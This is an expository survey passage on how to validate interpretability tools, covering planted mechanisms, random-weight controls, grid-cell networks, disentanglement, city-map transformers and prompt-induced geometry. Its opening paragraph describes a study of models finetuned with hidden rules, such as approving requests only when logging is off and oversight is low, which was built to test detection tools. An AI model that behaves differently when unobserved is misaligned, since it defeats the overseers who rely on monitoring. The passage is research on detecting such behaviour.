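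In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) finetuned 720 copies of a small language model to make yes/no decisions by hidden rules, such as approving a request only when logging is off and oversight is low. An AI agent saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the rest. Some models had also learned to explain their true rule, and asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When models gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and a method that translates intermediate layers into words did not reliably help.

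### Cases where there is nothing to find

A benchmark also needs cases with no mechanism to find, to catch tools that report one everywhere. The nonlinear maps that Sutter and colleagues tested would fail such a case, because they fitted an algorithm even to networks with random weights.

Korznikov and colleagues built a similar control for sparse autoencoders by keeping some of their parts at or near random values. On activations from real language models, these baselines scored 0.87 for how interpretable their features looked, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of causal editing, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoders 0.72. A score that is the same for learned and largely random features can't be evidence that an autoencoder has learned the model's features.

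The control can still contain some learned structure. In one baseline, the directions could move up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points, far enough to pick up much of a real feature. The baselines with completely frozen parts are cleaner controls, but they could still learn in the parts left free.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested benchmark scores using artificial data with known features. The data contained 16,384 features, but each autoencoder had room for only 4,096, so questions about the rarest features served as negative controls. Other controls were autoencoders with random weights and an ideal autoencoder built from the true directions. Two of the six scores failed several checks. On a real language model, both could fall as an autoencoder trained, which would suggest that training had made it worse.

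Hoang's third-stage and fourth-stage networks would make a good test pair for tools meant to detect whether a network uses a structure. A probe reads the sphere about equally well in both, but only the fourth-stage network relies on it. A tool that gives the same result for both is therefore detecting the sphere's presence rather than its use.

### Whether planted mechanisms mislead

Planted mechanisms are often cleaner than natural ones, which can make a tool look more capable than it is. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to read compiled weights and write out the original program. It reproduced more than 30 per cent of programs exactly, which they attribute to the simple form of the weights. Nobody would expect weights that simple in an ordinary language model. Narrow finetuning causes a related problem because it leaves strong traces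 in activations, which can reveal the planted material.

Geng and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In ordinary pretrained models, the behaviour score ranked the worse circuit higher in 18.0, 27.6 and 41.2 per cent of pairs under the three kinds of replacement, compared with 8.7, 12.0 and 28.9 per cent on InterpBench. The tasks, models and candidate circuits also differed, so cleaner mechanisms may not explain the whole gap. The pretrained models also lack a verified correct circuit to compare against. For one task, the circuit earlier researchers identified by hand reproduced only 34 per cent of the model's answers.

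Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled networks a minimum requirement. Zhong and colleagues argue that failure is more informative than success, because a tool that works poorly in a simple, controlled case is unlikely to work in a harder one.

A tool's failure on a planted mechanism implies failure on ordinary networks only if the planted case is easier in every way that matters to the tool, and it may not be. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their InterpBench networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained them until every swap succeeded. This could explain why some gradient-based tools did badly on these networks, and those tools might do better on ordinary ones. In *Pando*, the sparse autoencoders came from a ready-made collection for the original language model, so they may have lacked directions that finetuning created. The way a mechanism is planted can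 therefore cause a tool's failure as well as its success.

One way to check whether a tool's results on planted networks carry over to ordinary ones is to compare its behaviour on both kinds of network doing the same task. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on compiled, strictly trained and ordinarily trained networks, and measured accuracy after ablating the components it had rejected. The results for the ordinary networks correlated more closely with those for the strictly trained networks than with those for the compiled ones. This is some reason to trust InterpBench's strictly trained networks over compiled ones as a guide to how ACDC will behave on ordinary networks, though it doesn't show that ACDC finds the right circuit in an ordinary network.

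## Structure imposed unintentionally by data, readout targets or prompts

Designers may plant a mechanism deliberately to test a tool, but they can also impose a structure without noticing, through the outputs they ask for, the data they choose or the wording of a prompt. They may then mistake that structure for a discovery about the task, or even about the brain.

### From naming a shape to implying it

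| How the structure gets in | What one can predict before looking | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The loss names the shape, as with Hoang's sphere | The shape, its size and the coordinates that hold it | Whether training succeeds |
| The output targets imply the shape | Often its scale, sometimes its symmetry | Whether the network forms it internally |
| The training data contain it | That the information will probably be readable | What form it takes, and how prominent it is |
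| A prompt states it | Which relations a capable model should follow | Whether the activations take a matching shape |

The rows are ordered roughly from explicit to indirect ways of imposing structure, but the structure doesn't become steadily less predictable. A prompt that lists seven items in order may do more to determine the structure than a billion words of training text. Output targets can determine a pattern so precisely that one can calculate its spacing, even if nobody explicitly specified a hexagonal pattern. A long dispute in neuroscience concerned such a case.

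### Grid cells and networks that track position

Grid cells, which neuroscientists first described in 2005, are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain region that sends signals to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires at many places in a room, and those places form a hexagonal lattice. Grid cells are grouped into modules. The lattices of cells in one module share spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. The hippocampus has place cells, which each fire at one or a few places. Many researchers believe that grid cells serve path integration, which is tracking one's position by adding up one's movements.

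From 2018 on, several groups trained recurrent neural networks to do path integration. The networks received a velocity at each step and had to output the current position. Some units developed lattice-like activity. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues) reports that networks trained this way with nonnegative activity develop hexagonal grid cells. If so, the brain may have grid cells because it needs to integrate paths.

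A designer has to choose how the network's output encodes its position. The network could output two coordinates, or the activity of many simulated place cells, each with a preferred location. Sorscher and colleagues used place cells whose activity was a narrow bump minus a wider one, so that each cell was active near its preferred location and suppressed in a surrounding ring.

### The sweep of 11,000 networks

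For *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. They varied the architecture, nonlinearity, optimiser and output targets, mostly around settings that had produced grid cells before. A network counted as a path integrator if its error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score, a measure of hexagonal symmetry, above 0.8.

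Most of the networks learned to track position, but few met even this lenient standard for grid cells. No network that output coordinates or simple Gaussian bumps met it. Grid cells appeared in networks that output a "difference of softmaxes", in which the narrow and wide bumps are scaled to have the same total. The earlier papers had described a difference of two Gaussian bumps of equal height, but their code used softmaxes, and the equal-height version produced no grid cells.

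Schaeffer and colleagues also searched the range of bump heights in which theory allowed grids. Only one of 1,086 runs did better than the softmax networks, and two repeats of that run with different random starts did poorly. The width of the target bumps determined the lattice spacing, and nearly every network had only one module. When they gave the simulated place cells several fields of different sizes, as real ones have, the networks tracked position just as well but had no grid cells.

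### How the targets contain the lattice

One can write any pattern of activity across a room as a sum of waves. For a narrow bump of width σ₁ minus a wide one of width σ₂ with the same total, the strength of the waves with frequency k is proportional to

exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

This is zero at k = 0, because the two bumps cancel, and close to zero at high frequencies. It is largest in between, at

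k² = 2 ln(σ₂²/σ₁²) / (σ₂² − σ₁²)

With widths of 12 and 24 centimetres, the strongest waves repeat every 78 centimetres. Doubling both widths doubles that distance. A single Gaussian bump has no peak at a finite wavelength, since its strongest component is the constant one at k = 0. Two bumps of equal height don't produce one either, because the wide bump has a much larger total than the narrow one, so the two don't cancel at k = 0.

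A network with limited capacity does best to reproduce the strongest waves first. According to Sorscher and colleagues, the requirement that activity can't be negative then favours three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a hexagonal lattice. One can therefore predict much of the result from the targets before training, without considering movement. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, point out that simple autoencoders trained on these targets also developed grids, although they received no velocity input.

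The readout targets already explain the lattice, so the grids are close to circular evidence that path integration produces grid cells. This is a circular analysis of knowledge in Rubinov's sense.

### The reply

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that grid cells had appeared exactly where their theory predicted them and not where it predicted none, so on this view the sweep confirmed the theory.

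Schaeffer and colleagues disputed this. The reply had presented grids as robust to the width of the targets, but had tested only 11 to 13 centimetres. Across widths from 8 to 20 centimetres, grids often vanished, even when the critics increased their networks from 1,024 units to the 4,096 used in the reply. The reply's new code did produce lattices from simple Gaussian targets, but the lattices were square, and the code used a more elaborate network with dropout, which randomly switched off half the units in one layer during training. With less dropout, the lattices disappeared, while the network still tracked position. Even within the frequency range the theory required, most networks with difference-of-Gaussians targets had no grids.

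The reply is a better defense of the theory than of the headline claim that "networks trained to path-integrate develop grid cells". A theory may hold only under certain conditions, and this one always included the target as a condition. The headline omits that condition, and most networks trained to path-integrate don't develop grid cells. In the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), Fiete says that relaxing any of the requirements on the readout greatly weakens a network's ability to produce grid cells.

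The target would matter less if it resembled real place cells. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) checked two of the theory's assumptions against recordings of place cells and found that neither was likely to be true.

In another apparent success, the networks' activity predicted recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues found that networks whose activity varied in more independent directions had higher prediction scores. A regression with more directions to combine can fit more kinds of data, so a high score may be only weak evidence that the network resembles the brain. They offered this explanation as a conjecture, but two other groups then found the same relationship for vision and hearing.

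### What path integration adds

In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a review of two decades of theory, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) note that the bump targets alone, without path integration, produce lattices in two groups rotated 30 degrees from each other. Real modules don't show this split. When a network must also integrate paths, the lattices align into one module. Nothing in the targets favours this alignment, so it is better evidence for a link with path integration than the hexagons are.

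Even so, the grid cells in these networks may be another structure that can be read out but isn't used for the task in question. Dorrell and Whittington describe studies by Schøyen, Pettersen and their colleagues in which the networks could track position without their grid cells. Units with striped activity seemed to do the integration, each handling movement in one direction. Later work by Chu and colleagues suggests that the network then builds the lattice out of these stripes because the training loss rewards it.

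Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, derived grid cells without any place-cell targets. They required that activity be non-negative and limited, that different positions have distinguishable codes, and that each movement Δx have its own matrix T, which updates the code g in the same way everywhere:

g(x + Δx) = T(Δx) g(x)

The best code under these constraints had several modules of roughly hexagonal grid cells. The designers still imposed some structure indirectly, because their loss contains one length scale for the area the animal visits and another for how finely it must tell places apart. Together these favour a band of frequencies, much as the bumps did. But the designers didn't specify that there should be several modules, and they could trace where the modules came from.

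Dorrell and Whittington then compared versions with and without these ingredients. With few neurons, several modules appeared only if the code had to support path integration and the loss stopped rewarding the separation of places already easy to tell apart. Without path integration, the same loss gave cells with scattered fields. With more neurons than positions, every version gave place cells. This comparison is more informative than any single network with a lattice because it shows which ingredient each feature depends on.

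Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Principle of Isomorphism*, imposed a structure openly. Recordings show that the joint activity of a grid module lies on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, so they built a network whose activity had to lie on one. Hexagonal fields appeared only when the torus was of intermediate size. A small torus produced diffuse fields, and a large one produced fields closer to square. The torus is not a finding because it was built in, but the experiment did show that a torus does not guarantee hexagonal fields.

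### Grid and place cells from predicting sensations

In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) removed the spatial targets. They trained a network of 2,048 units to predict its next sensory input from its speed, how far it had turned, and noisy, partly hidden sensory input. After training, 58 units were grid-like and 307 were place-like.

This improves on a target made of place cells, though the designers' choices still matter. The simulated sensations are similar at nearby locations, so the training data contain information about the layout of the room. The network also follows Dale's law, under which a neuron either excites all the neurons it connects to or inhibits all of them. Removing this rule reduced the number of grid-like units in the half of the network that gets no direct input from 58 to 3. Wang and colleagues adopted the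 rule, with several other changes, after a simpler combination of existing models produced only stripes and irregular fields.

Real neurons generally obey Dale's law, so there is a reason to include it besides producing grid cells. That makes it a much better modelling assumption than unrealistic place cells. But the grid cells are less robust than the place cells. Ten random starts gave 30.0 ± 19.2 grid-like units, using a grid-score threshold of 0.3, and 299.4 ± 4.9 place-like ones. Hiding much of the sensory input also prevented grid-like activity. The sweep over 1,000 training configurations used a grid-score threshold of 0.1, far below the 0.8 in Schaeffer and colleagues' sweep.

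### Datasets that happen to suit the method

In unsupervised disentanglement, a chance match between method and data can substitute for labels. This is how variational autoencoders sometimes separate the factors despite Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, explain what the method contributes. The encoder adds independent noise to each coordinate. Because the model must also reconstruct the input well, this noise pushes the decoder to make small changes in different coordinates alter the image in perpendicular directions. The method therefore unintentionally behaves like principal component analysis locally.

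As a linear example, suppose that an image is s·u + c·v, where s is size, c is colour, both vary independently with variance 1, and u and v are fixed patterns of pixels. If u and v are perpendicular and have squared lengths of 1.1 and 1, the principal components separate size from colour perfectly. If the patterns are instead tilted so that u·v is 0.2, they are still 79 degrees apart, and anyone who knows them can recover both factors exactly. But the first principal component is now roughly proportional to 0.79s + 0.62c, which mixes size and colour heavily.

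In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) mildly altered each image in standard datasets. The alterations left the generating factors intact but slightly changed how much the images varied in different directions. The leading methods based on variational autoencoders then failed to disentangle the factors, while a method not based on them did as well as before.

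The people who made the original datasets chose factors that made sense to them, presumably without meaning to help these methods, and those factors happened to match the main axes of variation. A good score on such a dataset is evidence that the method can find factors laid out in this way, but poor evidence that it finds whatever factors generated the data, because the altered images had the same factors.

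### A map of cities that no network ever saw

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, studied a case where the designer knows exactly what the data contain. Park used the coordinates of 5,075 real cities to generate seven kinds of questions, such as the distance between two cities or whether two line segments cross. The transformers received only the answers and code names for the cities, not the coordinates.

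A linear probe could still read the coordinates from most of the networks trained on a single task. This is not very surprising, because distances alone determine a map except for its position, rotation and reflection. A network that learns to answer distance questions for all pairs must therefore somehow store much of the map. Park calls the linear form of the result non-trivial but expected.

The geometry was much harder to predict. Training on angles produced a two-dimensional sheet, training on distances produced thread-like structures, and training on compass directions produced separate clusters. Projections onto the probe's directions hid many of these differences, which is why Park warns that "linear probing only surfaces what we look for".

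Networks became more alike when they learned more tasks. Park compared them with centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two networks treat the same pairs of cities as similar and runs from 0 to 1. For networks with no task in common, the average alignment rose to about 0.85 in the later layers once each had learned two or three tasks. No loss rewarded similarity between networks, but training on more tasks might be expected to make the coordinates more prominent, since all the tasks share them. In a network trained on all seven tasks, the world map was visible in an ordinary principal component plot, without a probe.

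Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and trained the seven-task network further on questions about them. After training on some pairs of tasks, a probe fitted to the old cities located the new ones fairly well. When the pair included the distance task, the probe's errors were nearly ten times larger, and the new cities lay off the existing map. A network trained on the new cities from the start did not have this problem. So further training did not always add new cities to the network's map, even though that map was clear. Park describes this evidence as correlational.

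### Geometry on request

A prompt can impose a structure without changing the model's weights. In *Context is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told language models that the days of the week had a new order, such as one beginning Wednesday, Monday, and recorded the activation just before the model answered. They then measured the rank correlation between the distances among the days' average activations and the days' distances around a circle, arranged in either the prompt's order or the usual one. In Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, the correlation was 0.87 for the prompt's order and −0.03 for the usual order.

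The prompt could also change the kind of shape the model's representations formed. The same seven days formed a ring when the prompt described a cycle, and were arranged by level when it described a family tree. Nouns with no natural order, such as "river" and "chair", also formed trees. The effect depended on the model's ability. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model barely formed a ring, and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model kept the usual order of days.

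Averaging the activations could have produced some of these rings. Each item's average covered questions about what comes one to six steps later. Suppose the items are the twelve months and the activation contains only the upcoming answer, with an unrelated direction for each month. Neighbouring months then share five of their six answers, months two steps apart share four, and opposite months share none. Once the overall mean is subtracted, the averages form a perfect ring in the prompt's order, although the model has no ring for any single question. This can't happen with seven days, because every pair of days shares five answers.

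David and Fomin's controls make it unlikely that this explains the whole effect. They also recovered a ring when they analyzed each number of steps separately. The prompt's order still beat the usual order when the question only mentioned an item or asked for a short story.

The test of whether the model uses the ring is weaker than the paper suggests. It replaced the activation for one day with the activation for another, and the large Gemma model always answered with the day that followed the substitute in the prompt's order. When the prompt gave the usual order, the same edit produced the day that usually follows the substitute. This shows that the model uses the day's identity and the order given in the prompt. But a model that ignored the ring and looked up the next day in the prompt's list would give the same answers. The paper acknowledges that it does not show which direction in the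 geometry carries the effect. An edit that moved an activation part of the way around the ring would test that more directly.

### Varying the suspected choice

Researchers can detect an unnoticed imposition by changing the choice that may have caused it, keeping the task or the information the same, and checking whether the structure survives. This extends the controls on an imposing loss to choices that nobody thought of as impositions. The task or the information has to stay the same for the result to be informative. If more realistic place cells had also stopped the networks from tracking position, the grids might have disappeared only because training had failed. Likewise, Zietlow and colleagues' result would mean little if their changes had destroyed the factors.

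Varying a choice by degrees helps show its effect. The lattice spacing grew with the width of the target bumps, which is stronger evidence that the targets set the spacing than the presence or absence of a grid in a single network. When a structure persists across the versions, the explanation must lie in something they still share, which may be another unnoticed choice. For example, all of Park's networks were transformers that learned about the same cities.

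Researchers still dispute how much a theory's dependence on one choice should count against it. A reviewer of Dorrell and Whittington objected that researchers who adjust a model's parameters until grid cells appear can't then use those cells to show what grid cells are for. Dorrell and Whittington answered that almost every theory has parameters, and that a theory which works only in a narrow range is correct only in that range. Both points are reasonable, and which one applies depends on how the researchers chose the range. If they had an independent reason for it, such as recordings of real neurons, the lattice can still support a claim about the brain. If they chose it because it produced a lattice, they need to test the theory on something that didn't inform the choice, such as the number of modules or the way the lattice changes in a new room.
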